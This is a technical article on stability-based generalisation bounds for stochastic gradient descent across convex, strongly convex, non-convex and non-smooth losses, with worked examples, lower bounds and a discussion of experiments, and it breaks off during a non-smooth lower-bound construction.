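# Generalisation bounds for stochastic gradient descent on convex, strongly convex, non-convex and non-smooth losses

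## What the bounds measure and what they assume

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) is the method used to train most machine-learning models. It starts from initial values of the model's parameters, picks one training example, adjusts the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the error on that example, and repeats with another. Because this fits the parameters to the training examples, the error on those examples tends to be lower than the error on new data. A generalisation bound is a proven upper limit on this difference. For n training examples, the known bounds for SGD range from about 1/n, however long training lasts, to expressions that grow with every step until they exceed the largest possible error and are uninformative. The bounds depend heavily on the shape of the loss, the function that measures the model's error on an example.

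The theory is older than its use on SGD. *Sharper Bounds for Uniformly Stable Algorithms* (Bousquet, Klochkov and Zhivotovskiy, 2019) traces it to work in the 1970s by Vapnik and Chervonenkis and by Rogers and Wagner on how sensitive a learning rule is to single training examples. The classical guarantees for SGD covered only one pass over the data, with a fresh example at every step, but practitioners usually make many passes. *Train faster, generalize better* (Hardt, Recht and Singer, 2016) gave bounds for multiple passes, and much of the later work starts from those bounds. A held-out test set can measure the generalisation gap for any one trained model, while a bound shows which features of the loss and of the training keep the gap small.

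### Risk, gap and excess risk

Let z₁, …, zₙ be examples drawn independently from one unknown distribution, let w be the vector of d parameters, and let f(w; z) be the loss of w on example z. Two averages matter:

- population risk: F(w) = E f(w; z), the expected loss on a new example
- empirical risk: F̂(w) = (1/n) Σᵢ f(w; zᵢ), the average loss on the training examples

The generalisation gap is the difference between the two risks at the same w, F(w) − F̂(w). Hardt and colleagues subtract in the opposite order and call the result the generalisation error, and some authors reserve that term for the expected difference.

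Excess risk is F(w) minus the lowest population risk that any allowed w attains. It measures how good the model is, which the gap does not: a procedure that ignores the data and always returns the same w has an expected gap of exactly zero and may be useless. The two quantities are linked through the optimisation error, the amount by which the empirical risk of SGD's output exceeds the minimum of F̂. Hardt and colleagues show that

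expected excess risk ≤ expected gap + expected optimisation error.

Let w\* minimise the population risk F. The minimum of the empirical risk F̂ is at most F̂(w\*), whose expected value is F(w\*), so on average the best empirical risk is no higher than the best population risk. For convex losses there are good bounds on the optimisation error, so a bound on the generalisation gap can be used to judge the quality of the model. Good bounds on the optimisation error are mostly unavailable for non-convex losses. Park, Şimşekli and Erdogdu (2022), in *Generalization Bounds for Stochastic Gradient Descent via Localized ε-Covers*, list this as a limitation of their own non-convex result and add that stability-based bounds share it.

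### The update

One step of projected SGD with step size η is

wₜ = Π( wₜ₋₁ − η ∇f(wₜ₋₁; z) ),

where z is the example picked at step t and Π moves a point that has left the allowed domain back to the nearest point inside it. The domain is a convex set, here usually a ball of radius R. Projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points, so it does no harm to arguments that follow two runs of SGD side by side. Training stops after T steps. In practice each step often averages the gradient over a small batch of examples.

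SGD commonly picks the example for each step in one of two ways. Sampling with replacement draws uniformly from all n examples at every step, so the probability that a given example has not been drawn after n steps is close to 1/e, about 37%. Shuffling the data and going through it in that order uses each example exactly once per pass. Hardt and colleagues prove their stability bounds for both schemes.

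### Classes of loss

Four properties of the loss, as a function of w for each fixed z, do nearly all the work in the theorems:

- **L-Lipschitz:** |f(w; z) − f(w′; z)| ≤ L‖w − w′‖. For a differentiable loss on a convex domain this amounts to gradients of length at most L.
- **β-smooth:** ‖∇f(w; z) − ∇f(w′; z)‖ ≤ β‖w − w′‖. The gradient cannot change abruptly.
- **Convex:** f(w; z) ≥ f(w′; z) + ⟨∇f(w′; z), w − w′⟩. The function lies above all its tangents.
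- **μ-strongly convex:** the same inequality with (μ/2)‖w − w′‖² added on the right. The function rises above its tangents at least as fast as a quadratic.

The table gives a simple loss for each class. The inputs x have length at most 1, and the labels y in the logistic and hinge losses are +1 or −1.

| Loss on one example | Convexity | Smoothness | Lipschitz |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared: ½(w − z)² | strongly convex, μ = 1 | β = 1 | only on a bounded domain |
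| Logistic: log(1 + exp(−y⟨w, x⟩)) | convex | β = 1/4 | L = 1 |
| Hinge: max(0, 1 − y⟨w, x⟩) | convex | non-smooth | L = 1 |
| Two-weight network: ½(a·tanh(bx) − y)² | non-convex | on a bounded domain | only on a bounded domain |

The squared loss in the top row is strongly convex because it curves upward whichever way w moves, and its vector version, ½‖w − z‖², is also strongly convex with μ = 1. In regression, the loss ½(⟨w, x⟩ − y)² depends on w only through ⟨w, x⟩. It stays constant when w moves at right angles to x, so for d > 1 it is convex but not strongly convex. Adding a regulariser (μ/2)‖w‖², which penalises large parameters, makes it μ-strongly convex, and does the same for the logistic and hinge losses. Theorems that assume strong convexity are therefore very often about regularised losses.

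The hinge loss has a kink at y⟨w, x⟩ = 1, where its gradient jumps from −yx to zero. Two parameter vectors on either side of the kink can be arbitrarily close and still receive different updates, so a single step may push them apart by as much as η. With a smooth loss, the separation after one step is at most a constant multiple of the separation before it. *Stability of Stochastic Gradient Descent on Nonsmooth Convex Losses* (Bassily, Feldman and colleagues, 2020) proves lower bounds showing that SGD can be inherently less stable without smoothness. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Stability and Generalization for Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Lei and Ying, 2020) covers losses ranging from smooth to kinked by assuming that the gradient changes by at most a constant times a power of the distance between parameter vectors.

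The network's loss is not convex. Flipping the signs of both a and b leaves the output unchanged, so if (a, b) fits an example with y ≠ 0 perfectly, (−a, −b) does too. Halfway between them, both weights are zero, so the output is zero and the loss is positive. A convex loss that is zero at two points cannot be positive between them. Replacing tanh with the popular ReLU function max(0, ·) adds kinks, which make the loss non-smooth as well as non-convex.

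Strong convexity and the Lipschitz property pull against each other. Strong convexity forces the gradients at any two points to differ by at least μ times the distance between the points. Gradients of length at most L can differ by at most 2L. Both can hold only on a domain of diameter 2L/μ or less, and on the whole space strongly convex losses have unbounded gradients. Theorems that assume both therefore use projection, and L in them means the largest gradient on the domain. Hardt and colleagues show that a suitable domain exists for regularised problems. If the unregularised loss is non-negative and equals 1 at w = 0, the regularised minimiser lies within √(2/μ) of the origin, because farther out the penalty alone exceeds the cost of staying at zero. One should still remember that L is then no free-standing constant, since it usually grows with R. (Park and colleagues relax the requirement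 by applying it only after subtracting the regulariser.)

### Three kinds of guarantee

Let w be the output of SGD. It depends on the random sample and on the random picks, and so the gap is a random number. Theorems limit it in three different senses:

- the expected gap, |E[F(w) − F̂(w)]|
- the expected absolute gap, E|F(w) − F̂(w)|
- the gap of one run, by a number that |F(w) − F̂(w)| stays below with probability at least 1 − δ

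Positive and negative values cancel in the expected gap, but not in the other two. Wang, Deng and colleagues, in *A Survey of Generalization in Randomized Optimization Algorithms*, warn against conflating expected bounds with high-probability ones. Papers regularly compare a 1/n rate for one kind of bound with a 1/√n rate for another as though both bounds measured the same thing.

Estimating a mean shows both rates in one algorithm. Let the examples be real numbers with mean m and variance σ², and let the loss be ½(w − z)². The sample mean z̄ minimises the empirical risk. With step size 1/t at step t, SGD reaches z̄ exactly in one pass, because its update, wₜ = (1 − 1/t)wₜ₋₁ + (1/t)zₜ, computes a running average.

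The population risk at any w is ½σ² + ½(w − m)². The sample mean has variance σ²/n, so the expected population risk at z̄ is ½σ² + σ²/(2n). The empirical risk at z̄ is half the average squared distance of the examples from their own mean. That comes out slightly too small as an estimate of ½σ², because z̄ sits closer to the examples than m does, and its expected value is ½σ² − σ²/(2n). Subtracting,

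expected gap = σ²/n.

The calculation uses no inequalities. In *Tightening Mutual Information Based Bounds on Generalization Error*, Bu, Zou and Veeravalli (2019) do the same calculation for Gaussian vectors, with the full squared loss rather than half of it, and get 2σ²d/n, which agrees. The expected excess risk is σ²/(2n), half the gap. The other half arises because the expected empirical risk is below the minimum population risk.

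Now take a single sample. A little algebra gives its gap exactly:

F(z̄) − F̂(z̄) = (z̄ − m)² + ½[ σ² − (1/n) Σᵢ (zᵢ − m)² ].

The first term has expected value σ²/n. The second has mean zero, but in any one sample it is the error in estimating a variance from n draws. For Gaussian data, its standard deviation is σ²/√(2n). With σ² = 1 and n = 10,000, the expected gap is 0.0001 and the typical fluctuation is about 0.007, roughly 70 times larger. The gap is negative in nearly half of all samples. The expected gap is therefore of order 1/n, even though the expected absolute gap and the gap of one run are of order 1/√n.

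The second term is also the gap at w = m, and m does not depend on the sample. The fluctuation therefore has little to do with learning. It arises because the loss varies between examples even at the best parameters. If z is m + σ or m − σ with equal probability, every example has the same loss at m, so the second term vanishes and the gap is of order 1/n even in a single run.

The expected gap can shrink more slowly than the 1/n in this example. Bu and colleagues also analyse the loss −⟨w, z⟩ for unit vectors w in the plane and standard Gaussian z. Every w has population risk zero, the minimiser of the empirical risk points along the sample mean, and the expected gap is √(π/(2n)). This loss has no curvature to keep w near any particular point, so sampling noise alone determines the minimiser's direction. A bound may also be much looser than the gap. In mean estimation, the standard example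 in *Fast Rate Information-theoretic Bounds on Generalization Errors* (2023), a general-purpose bound based on how much information w carries about each example shrinks only like 1/√n, while the true expected gap shrinks like 1/n.

The expected gap can be small even when the gap in individual runs is large. *Formal limitations of sample-wise information-theoretic generalization bounds* (Harutyunyan, Ver Steeg and Galstyan, 2022) constructs a learner for which this happens. The learner outputs a division of all possible examples into groups of n, one of which is the training set. An example's loss is 0 or 1 according to the parity of all the bits in its group, so all the training examples have the same loss. That loss is 0 or 1 with equal probability, while the population risk stays near 1/2. The expected gap is exactly zero, but the absolute gap is at least 1/4 in at least half of all runs.

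### The baseline for fixed parameters

Suppose somebody fixes w before seeing the data, and the losses of w on any two examples differ by at most B. The empirical risk is then an average of n independent numbers from an interval of length B, and Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that it strays from its mean by ε or more to 2exp(−2nε²/B²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for ε gives, with probability at least 1 − δ,

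|F(w) − F̂(w)| ≤ B√(log(2/δ)/(2n)).

For B = 1, n = 10,000 and δ = 0.05, the right-hand side is about 0.014. A practitioner can use the same formula to judge how accurate an estimate from a test set of 10,000 examples is. No general bound for a single run can improve on the order of this formula. Feldman and Vondrák (2019), in *High probability generalization bounds for uniformly stable algorithms with nearly optimal rate*, point out that a term of order √(log(1/δ)/n) is necessary even for an algorithm that always outputs the same function. The sharpest theorem for stable algorithms, in *Algorithmic Stability I* (2026), still has a sampling term of order 1/√n.

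Hoeffding's inequality does not apply to trained parameters because they depend on the examples being averaged. A model that memorises its training set can have zero empirical risk and any population risk. Stability analysis addresses this by bounding the gap between the two risks by how much the output changes when one training example changes. Uniform convergence makes Hoeffding's bound hold simultaneously for every parameter vector in a set, but the bound loosens as the set grows. A third view is that the gap is the wrong quantity to study, because a model that fits noisy data perfectly has a gap equal to its whole population risk, even if no other model would do better on new data.

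Whichever view a bound comes from, its rate depends on at most four quantities of practical interest. The sample size n determines how fast the bound falls. Halving a 1/√n bound requires four times as much data, while halving a 1/n bound requires twice as much. The number of steps T determines whether the bound remains useful over long training. A bound that grows like T/n does not fall with more data if the number of passes stays the same. The step size η often enters through its sum over all steps, which is ηT for a constant step size but grows only like log T when the step size falls as 1/t. The dimension d is the easiest to miss because it can be part of the constants. Park and colleagues note that standard Gaussian inputs have length of order √d, so a bound proportional to the length of the inputs depends on the dimension even if d never appears in the formula.

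## Smooth losses: how one changed example spreads through training

Suppose someone trains a model on n examples, swaps one of them for another, and trains again with the same random picks. If the two models have nearly the same loss on every possible example, neither depends much on the example that changed, and the expected generalisation gap must be small. Hardt and colleagues used this idea to derive bounds for SGD by comparing the two runs step by step. Their bounds hold for every data distribution and do not involve the dimension d. They assume a smooth loss; for convex losses with kinks, a further term of order η√T appears.

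### From stability to the gap

An algorithm A is ε-uniformly stable if

E[ f(A(S); z) − f(A(S′); z) ] ≤ ε

for every example z and for every two samples S and S′ of size n that differ in one example. The expectation is over the algorithm's random picks only. If A is ε-uniformly stable, its expected gap is at most ε in absolute value.

To prove this, let S = (z₁, …, zₙ) be the training sample, draw n more examples z′₁, …, z′ₙ from the same distribution, and write S⁽ⁱ⁾ for the sample S with z′ᵢ in place of zᵢ. A model trained on S has never met z′ᵢ, so

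E F(A(S)) = (1/n) Σᵢ E f(A(S); z′ᵢ).

The training loss has a similar form. Since zᵢ and z′ᵢ have the same distribution, exchanging them does not alter any expected value, and

E F̂(A(S)) = (1/n) Σᵢ E f(A(S); zᵢ) = (1/n) Σᵢ E f(A(S⁽ⁱ⁾); z′ᵢ).

The i-th terms of the two sums both evaluate a model on z′ᵢ, and the training sets of the two models differ in one example. Each pair of terms therefore differs by at most ε, and so do the averages.

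The definition covers the worst pair of samples and the worst test example, while the proof only ever uses averages over random ones. Uniform stability is thus a stronger property than the gap requires. What makes it attractive is that it can be checked without knowing anything about the data. For an L-Lipschitz loss it is enough to bound the distance between the final parameters of the two runs:

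ε ≤ L · E‖w_T − w′_T‖.

### The growth recursion

Let δₜ = ‖wₜ − w′ₜ‖ be the distance between the two runs after t steps. Both start from the same point, so δ₀ = 0, and both use the same sequence of picks.

With probability 1 − 1/n, SGD picks an example that the two samples share. Both runs then apply the same update to two different points, which multiplies their distance by at most some factor ρ that depends on the shape of the loss. With probability 1/n, SGD picks the changed example, and the runs apply different updates. One can split the effect in two. Applying the same update at both points costs a factor ρ as before. Replacing one update by the other at a single point then moves the result by at most 2ηL, since neither gradient is longer than L. Averaging over the two cases gives

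E δₜ₊₁ ≤ ρ · E δₜ + 2ηL/n.

Nearly all stability analyses of SGD are variations on this line. Wang and colleagues describe the analyses of momentum, added noise, delayed gradients and decentralised training as changes to the factor ρ, the 1/n term or an extra error term.

The one-dimensional loss (λ/2)w² shows how ρ depends on the curvature λ. A gradient step of size η takes w to (1 − ηλ)w, so it multiplies the distance between any two points by ρ = |1 − ηλ|. The points move closer together if λ is positive and η is less than 2/λ, stay the same distance apart if λ is zero, and move further apart if λ is negative.

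- **Expansive step, ρ = 1 + ηβ.** This holds for every β-smooth loss. The gradients at v and w differ by at most β‖v − w‖, so one step adds at most ηβ‖v − w‖ to the distance.
- **Non-expansive step, ρ = 1.** This holds for β-smooth convex losses when η ≤ 2/β. Write g for the difference between the gradients at v and w. Convexity and smoothness together imply ⟨g, v − w⟩ ≥ ‖g‖²/β. The squared distance after the step is ‖v − w‖² − 2η⟨g, v − w⟩ + η²‖g‖², which is at most ‖v − w‖² − η(2/β − η)‖g‖². For η ≤ 2/β this is no more than ‖v − w‖².
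- **Contractive step, ρ = 1 − ημ.** This holds for β-smooth, μ-strongly convex losses when η ≤ 1/β. Split the loss into (μ/2)‖w‖² and a remainder φ, which is still convex and smooth. A gradient step on the whole loss is then the same as a slightly longer gradient step on φ, followed by shrinking the result by the factor 1 − ημ. The step on φ is non-expansive, so only the shrinking counts.

### The rates for convex and strongly convex losses

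For convex losses ρ = 1, and the recursion just adds up the disturbances. After T steps the expected distance is at most (2L/n) Σₜ ηₜ, so

expected gap ≤ (2L²/n) Σₜ ηₜ.

Each SGD step has length at most ηₜL, so the total length of its path is at most L Σₜ ηₜ. The bound is therefore 2L/n times this maximum length, so it grows as training adds steps.

The same bound holds when the order of the picks is fixed in advance, as in *Certification-Enhanced Generalization Bounds* (Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, 2026). Replacing example i then changes the loss by at most 2L² times the sum of the step sizes for the steps that use example i. Averaging over i counts every step once and again gives (2L²/n) Σₜ ηₜ.

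With strong convexity and a constant step size, each step removes a fraction ημ of the distance and adds at most 2ηL/n on average. The two effects balance at a distance of 2L/(μn), and since the runs start together, the expected distance never exceeds that value. Hence, for any T,

expected gap ≤ 2L²/(μn).

The step size cancels because a larger step creates a larger disturbance but also makes it decay faster, within roughly 1/(ημ) steps. The theorem is for projected SGD, since L would otherwise be infinite.

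Hardt and colleagues prove a similar bound for the decreasing steps 1/(μt) common in optimisation theory. If the loss lies between 0 and M, the bound is (2L² + βM)/(μn). The extra term, βM/(μn), comes from the first β/μ steps, which are too long to be contractive. They handle these steps with an argument from their analysis of non-convex losses.

### Non-convex losses and the burn-in

Without convexity, each step may multiply the distance by 1 + ηₜβ, and the product of these factors over the whole run is about exp(β Σₜ ηₜ). This product grows only polynomially in T if the step sizes sum to order log T, which is why stability theorems for non-convex losses usually assume steps of c/t, as *Generalization Bounds of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Ma, Sui and colleagues, 2026) explains.

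With such steps, a disturbance that enters at step t can grow by a factor of about (T/t)^(βc) by the end of training. Early disturbances matter most, because the early steps are the longest and their disturbances have the most time to grow. Adding up the disturbances from step 1 onwards gives a bound of order T^(βc)/n. For βc = 1 the bound is of order T/n, no better than for a convex loss with constant steps.

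What saves the argument is that SGD is unlikely to meet the changed example early. The chance that it does so within the first t₀ steps is at most t₀/n, whether SGD samples with replacement or shuffles the data. Hardt and colleagues call these first steps a burn-in period, and treat two cases:

- If the changed example has appeared by step t₀, they stop following the distance altogether and use only the fact that two losses between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1. This contributes at most t₀/n.
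- If it has not appeared, the two runs are still at the same point after t₀ steps. The recursion starts from there, when the steps are already short, and contributes at most (2L²/(β(n − 1))) · (T/t₀)^(βc).

A long burn-in makes the first contribution large and the other one small. The sum is smallest when t₀ is about (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)), and then

expected gap ≤ ((1 + 1/(βc))/(n − 1)) · (2cL²)^(1/(βc+1)) · T^(βc/(βc+1)).

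The exponent of T is now below 1 for every c. When βc = 1, the bound is of order √T/n, which goes to zero as n grows, provided T grows more slowly than n². In this sense, a network can make many passes over its data and keep a small gap.

The assumption that the loss is bounded matters only when the changed example appears early, in the first t₀ steps. If the loss lies between 0 and M, that case contributes Mt₀/n. If the loss is unbounded, that contribution has no cap, and the rate becomes T^(βc)/n. The convex rate and the strongly convex rate for constant steps don't require a bounded loss.

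Full-batch gradient descent has no such burn-in, because it uses all n examples at every step. The changed example therefore affects training from the first step, with weight 1/n. For convex losses this makes little difference, and the bound is again of order ηT/n. For non-convex losses, Hardt and colleagues could not prove reasonable stability for the full-batch method.

Several common training techniques directly change the quantities in the recursion. Weight decay shrinks the parameters a little at every step. It is equivalent to adding (μ/2)‖w‖² to the loss, and it lowers the expansion factor from 1 + ηβ to 1 + η(β − μ). Clipping long gradients lowers L. Dropout sets a random part of the update to zero, and if this cuts the update's expected length to a fraction s, then sL can replace L in the bounds. These effects could explain why the techniques help, although each result proves only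 that an upper bound falls.

### The same run under different step sizes

With n = 50,000 examples, T = 500,000 steps make ten passes over a dataset the size of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs. Suppose L = β = 1 and losses lie between 0 and 1. With a constant step size of 0.1, the step sizes add up to 50,000, so the convex bound is 2. This gives no information, since the gap cannot exceed 1. The bound already exceeds 1 after the fifth pass. For μ = 0.01, the strongly convex bound is 2/(0.01 × 50,000) = 0.004.

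With steps of 1/t, the step sizes sum to only about 13.7, and the convex bound falls to 0.0005. The non-convex bound for the same steps is 0.04. It is smallest with a burn-in of 1,000 steps, where each of the two cases contributes about 0.02. Without the burn-in argument, the recursion would give a bound of 20.

The rates as usually quoted therefore mix two things. In the overview by Wang and colleagues, the convex theorem allows any steps up to 2/β, the strongly convex one steps up to 1/β, and the non-convex one only c/t. Reading down such a list, it looks as if convex losses were hundreds of times worse than strongly convex ones and non-convex losses lay somewhere between. Applying the recursion to every class with both schedules gives a different picture:

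| Loss | Constant steps, η = 0.1 | Steps 1/t |
|---|---|---|
| Strongly convex, μ = 0.01 | 0.004 | 0.0005 |
| Convex | 2 | 0.0005 |
| Non-convex | no bound below 1 after the first pass | 0.04 |

With steps of 1/t, strong convexity of this size hardly matters: over 500,000 steps, it shrinks an initial disturbance by only about 13%. With constant steps, the bound is useful only with strong convexity. For non-convex losses and constant steps, the distance can grow by 10% per step, so the analysis has to treat almost the whole run as burn-in. The bound is then close to T/n, which is just an upper limit on the probability that SGD has used the changed example at all.

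With L = 1 and steps of 1/t, the parameters can move a distance of at most 13.7 in 500,000 steps, and the last nine of the ten passes account for at most 2.3 of that. A model that barely moves has a small generalisation gap, but it may also have a large training loss. Ma and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a common image classifier, on CIFAR-10 and found that steps proportional to 1/√t reached better training and test accuracy in less time than steps proportional to 1/t. They also prove a bound for 1/√t steps in networks whose output scales as a fixed power of the weights. Only the direction of the weights affects classification in these networks, and Ma and colleagues show that the effective steps in direction can still shrink like 1/t. The sum in the exponential then grows only like log T.

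For convex losses one can choose the step size to balance the gap against the optimisation error. Hardt and colleagues do this for the average of all the iterates, which has half the stability bound of the last one, namely ηTL²/n. If SGD starts at distance D from a minimiser of the empirical risk, the classical optimisation bound is D²/(2ηT) + ηL²/2. The best constant step size makes the sum

(DL/√n) · √((n + 2T)/T),

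and this bounds the expected excess risk too. The square root is √3 after one pass and tends to √2 as T grows. The result therefore does not deteriorate with longer training, but only because the prescribed step size falls roughly like 1/T. In the running example with D = 1, it is about 0.0003 instead of 0.1, and the excess risk is at most 0.0065. The classical analysis of a single pass gives DL/√n, about 0.0045. Stability does not beat it, but it covers the further passes to which the classical analysis does not apply.

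The numbers above are not typical of neural networks, where L and β are rarely close to 1. According to Elmecker-Plakolm and Wicker, bounding the stability constants analytically gives vacuous results even for small networks. They instead compute a bound by tracking a region that provably contains every set of parameters that training could reach after a change to the data.

### What the distance does in real networks

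Hardt and colleagues also measured the distance between the runs. They removed one random example from the training set and kept the rest as S. To make S′, they put the removed example in the place of a random member of S. They then trained the same network on both with the same random seed, recorded the distance between the parameters of each layer every 100 updates, and recorded training and test error once per pass. They did this for four kinds of network:

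- a convolutional network with three convolutional layers on CIFAR-10, for up to 60 passes
- a smaller convolutional network on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with batches of 60 examples
- AlexNet, a large image classifier of the time, on ImageNet
- a two-layer recurrent network with 200 units per layer on the Penn Treebank, a text corpus with 929,000 training words

The CIFAR-10 experiments used constant step sizes, without weight decay, dropout or data augmentation, so that only training time and step size would influence the outcome. The network still reached a test error below 20%.

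Halving the step size roughly halved the gap, both for classification error and for the loss used in training, and this was clearest on CIFAR-10. The distance between the two runs' parameters grew more slowly than linearly in the number of steps, although the theory for constant step sizes allows exponential growth. The gap and this distance tended to rise together. On ImageNet, the parameters drifted apart much faster when the substituted example came at the start of a pass than at the end. Among AlexNet variants of different sizes, model size affected the gap much less than step size did.

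The dependence on step size is what the *convex* bound suggests, but none of these losses is convex, and the non-convex theorem does not usefully cover constant steps. The experiments therefore support the idea that the gap follows the distance between the runs, while showing that the worst-case estimate of that distance is far too pessimistic. The evidence for the idea is suggestive rather than strong, because distance and gap both increase during training and would look related whether or not one causes the other. The step-size result is better evidence, since the experimenters varied the step size directly. The experiments also replace a random example, so they test typical sensitivity rather than the sensitivity to the worst replacement that defines uniform stability.

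### How much room is left for improvement

Could a cleverer proof lower the bounds? Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Stability of SGD*, show that for convex and strongly convex losses it could not, apart from constants, as long as the proof goes through uniform stability. They construct a smooth, Lipschitz, convex loss and two samples differing in one example for which

ε ≥ (L/(2n)) Σₜ ηₜ,

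and a μ-strongly convex loss for which ε ≥ 1/(16μn) at step size 1/(2β). These match the upper bounds in n, in μ and in the sum of the step sizes. The convex result was not entirely new. Bassily and colleagues point out that Chen, Jin and Yu had obtained sharp stability lower bounds for smooth convex losses in 2018. Their route was indirect: since no method can learn well from too few examples, a method that optimises well cannot be too stable.

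The construction of Zhang and colleagues is more explicit. It uses the loss

f(w; z) = ½ wᵀAw − y xᵀw,

where the example z consists of x and y. All examples share the same curvature, given by the matrix A, and differ only in the direction in which they pull w. The changed example has x = v in one sample and x = −v in the other, with y = ½ in both. The vector v is a direction in which the curvature of the loss is exactly λ, and it is at right angles to the x of every other example. The two runs can then differ only along v. Each step multiplies their distance by 1 − ηλ, and each use of the changed example adds η. On average,

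E δₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηλ) E δₜ + η/n.

Here the growth recursion holds with equality. The distance grows like the sum of the step sizes when λ = 0, levels off near 1/(μn) when λ = μ, and grows exponentially in that sum when λ is negative. A quadratic is not Lipschitz on the whole space, so the convex case uses a function that is quadratic on a region SGD never leaves and linear outside it.

The construction works because no other example in the sample counteracts movement along v. Zhang and colleagues call it a corner case. In ordinary data, other examples constrain most of the directions in which a single example can move the parameters, so assumptions about the distribution can help.

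For non-convex losses they arrive at a different rate from the one above. With steps of about a/(βt), a below 0.1 and T > n, the quadratic with negative curvature gives ε ≥ T^a/(6n^(1+a)). The version of the paper published in 2022 pairs this with an upper bound for steps of a/(βt),

ε ≤ 16L² T^a/n^(1+a),

where the 2021 version had an additional factor of log n for sampling with replacement. Zhang and colleagues present this as an improvement on T^(a/(1+a))/n whenever T^(a/(1+a)) is less than n, which is a wide range, and they do not assume a bounded loss.

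The improved upper bound cannot be right as stated. The detailed proof in the 2021 version considers each step t at which SGD might first pick the changed example, and bounds the final distance in that case by (2L/n)(T/t)^a. The factor 1/n is the chance of picking the example at a given step, so it does not belong in a bound that assumes the example has already been picked.

A loss with a single parameter confirms the problem. Let f(w; z) = 3/8 − w²/2 − zw, with w and z both between −½ and ½, and use steps of 1/t. This loss stays between 0 and ½ and has L = β = 1. Both runs start at w = 0. The shared examples all have z = 0, and the changed example has z = ½ in one sample and z = −½ in the other. Neither run moves until SGD picks the changed example at some step t, which sends the runs to 1/(2t) and −1/(2t). After that, each step s multiplies the distance between the runs by at least 1 +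 1/s, until they reach opposite ends of the interval.

With n = 50,000 and T = 500,000, the two runs reach the ends of the interval in time if t is at most 706. This happens with probability about 1.4%, and their losses on the changed example then differ by ½. Uniform stability is therefore at least 0.007, which exceeds the improved bound of 0.0032 for a = 1 but not the original bound of 0.04. Both theories allow the projection that keeps w in the interval. In general, the example gives a stability of about √T/(2n), so for βc = 1 the rate of Hardt and colleagues already has the right order in both T and n.

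Stability is worse with constant steps. For a non-convex quadratic with a constant step size proportional to a, Zhang and colleagues prove ε ≥ exp(aT/2)/n². The bound can be that large only because the loss is unbounded, but bounding the loss does not make constant steps stable. In the one-parameter example with η = 0.1, the runs reach opposite ends within 25 steps after the changed example is first picked. After one pass the stability is about 0.3, and more data does not lower it. Any useful bound for constant steps on non-convex losses, including one that holds for unlimited training time, needs assumptions beyond smoothness and bounded gradients.

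All of these lower bounds are on worst-case stability, not on the generalisation gap. If a distribution always produces the same example, every training set is n copies of it, so the empirical and population risks are equal and the gap is zero for any algorithm and any T. Uniform stability is unchanged, because it is defined over all possible samples, including ones this distribution never produces. Zhang and colleagues remark that the steady deterioration in their convex example is not common in practice, and they leave open whether similar lower bounds hold for stability averaged over the data.

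The growth of the upper bounds might be an artefact of the analysis, so a lower bound on the risk is needed to show whether long training does harm. *Lower Generalization Bounds for GD and SGD in Smooth Stochastic Convex Optimization* (2023) proves that longer training can lead to overfitting even for smooth convex losses if no parameters fit all the data perfectly. If some parameters do, its lower bounds leave open the possibility that longer training reduces the population risk.

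## Convex losses without smoothness

The convex rate for smooth losses relies on the fact that a step on an example that both runs share does not move them apart. This fails at a kink, however small the step size. For example, the hinge loss for the input x = 1 and the label y = 1 is max(0, 1 − w), which has slope −1 below w = 1 and zero above. Suppose one run is at w = 0.99 and the other at w = 1.01, and both take a step of size 0.1 on this example. The first run moves to 1.09 and the second stays where it is, so the distance between them grows from 0.02 to 0.08.

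Convexity still limits the damage. Let v and w be the parameters of the two runs, and let g be the difference between their subgradients. (A subgradient is the slope of a tangent that stays below the function. At a kink there are several, and SGD may use any of them.) As for smooth losses, the squared distance after the step is

‖v − w‖² − 2η⟨g, v − w⟩ + η²‖g‖².

For a smooth loss and a small enough step, the middle term outweighs the last one. Without smoothness, convexity guarantees only that ⟨g, v − w⟩ ≥ 0. Since ‖g‖ is at most 2L, the squared distance can grow by up to 4η²L² per step, and it grows by the full amount only when g is perpendicular to v − w. T such steps in a row produce a distance of 2ηL√T.

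With a single parameter, the gradients of the two runs cannot differ in a direction perpendicular to the line between the runs, and kinks in the loss do not weaken the stability bound. Convexity then means that a step on a shared example moves the two runs towards each other. They may overshoot, but the new distance is at most the larger of the old distance and 2ηL. Only steps on the changed example can increase a distance that has reached 2ηL, so the expected distance after T steps is at most 2ηLT/n, the same bound as for smooth losses. The additional instability of non-smooth losses therefore arises only when there is more than one parameter.

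### The stability bound

Bassily and colleagues turn this into a bound on argument stability, the distance between the final parameters of the two runs. The growth recursion for smooth losses tracks the distance itself, whereas here it is easier to track the square. Every step may add 4η²L² to the squared distance, and a step on the changed example may add a further 4ηLδₜ, where δₜ is the current distance. Suppose the changed example comes up k times in T steps, and the distance is at its largest at the end. Then

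δ_T² ≤ 4η²L²T + 4ηLk · δ_T.

Completing the square gives δ_T ≤ 2ηL√T + 4ηLk. The expected value of k is T/n, so

E δ_T ≤ 2ηL√T + 4ηLT/n,

and the expected gap is at most L times this. If SGD goes through the data in a fixed order, a bound of the same form holds with certainty for every order, with no need to reshuffle between passes.

The second term is the smooth bound, up to a factor of 2. The new term, 2ηL√T, does not contain n because it comes from the steps on shared examples. Once the runs have separated, every later step can push them further apart, whatever the size of the dataset. More data reduces this term only by delaying the separation. During the first pass, the chance that SGD has used the changed example is at most T/n, so Bassily and colleagues multiply the new term by min{1, T/n}. After the first pass, this factor is 1. For a fixed step size and a fixed number of passes,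 a larger dataset makes the bound larger, since T grows with n.

In the running example with η = 0.1, the bound on the gap is about 145 instead of 2 and exceeds 1 within the first pass.

Steps of 1/t give a much better bound, though the theorem for general step sizes doesn't show this. It replaces η√T with the square root of the sum of the squared step sizes, which for steps of 1/t is about 1.28 and doesn't shrink as n grows. But the steps before the first use of the changed example contribute nothing, as in the burn-in argument for non-convex losses. If that first use comes at step t, the remaining squared steps add up to about 1/t. Averaging over the random time of the first use gives a bound of about 2L²√(π/n) for this term, and about 0.017 in total for the running example. The bound for smooth losses is 0.0005 and shrinks like 1/n instead of 1/√n.

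### A loss that reaches the bound

The bound might be pessimistic, since it assumes a right angle at every step. Bassily and colleagues show that a convex loss can produce them. Their loss acts on q = min{T, 1/η²} coordinates, so the construction needs at least that many parameters. An ordinary example has the loss

max{0, w₁ − ν, …, w_q − ν}

for a tiny positive ν. One sample consists of ordinary examples only. In the other sample, a single example has the loss −(w₁ + … + w_q)/K instead, where K is very large. Both runs start at the origin.

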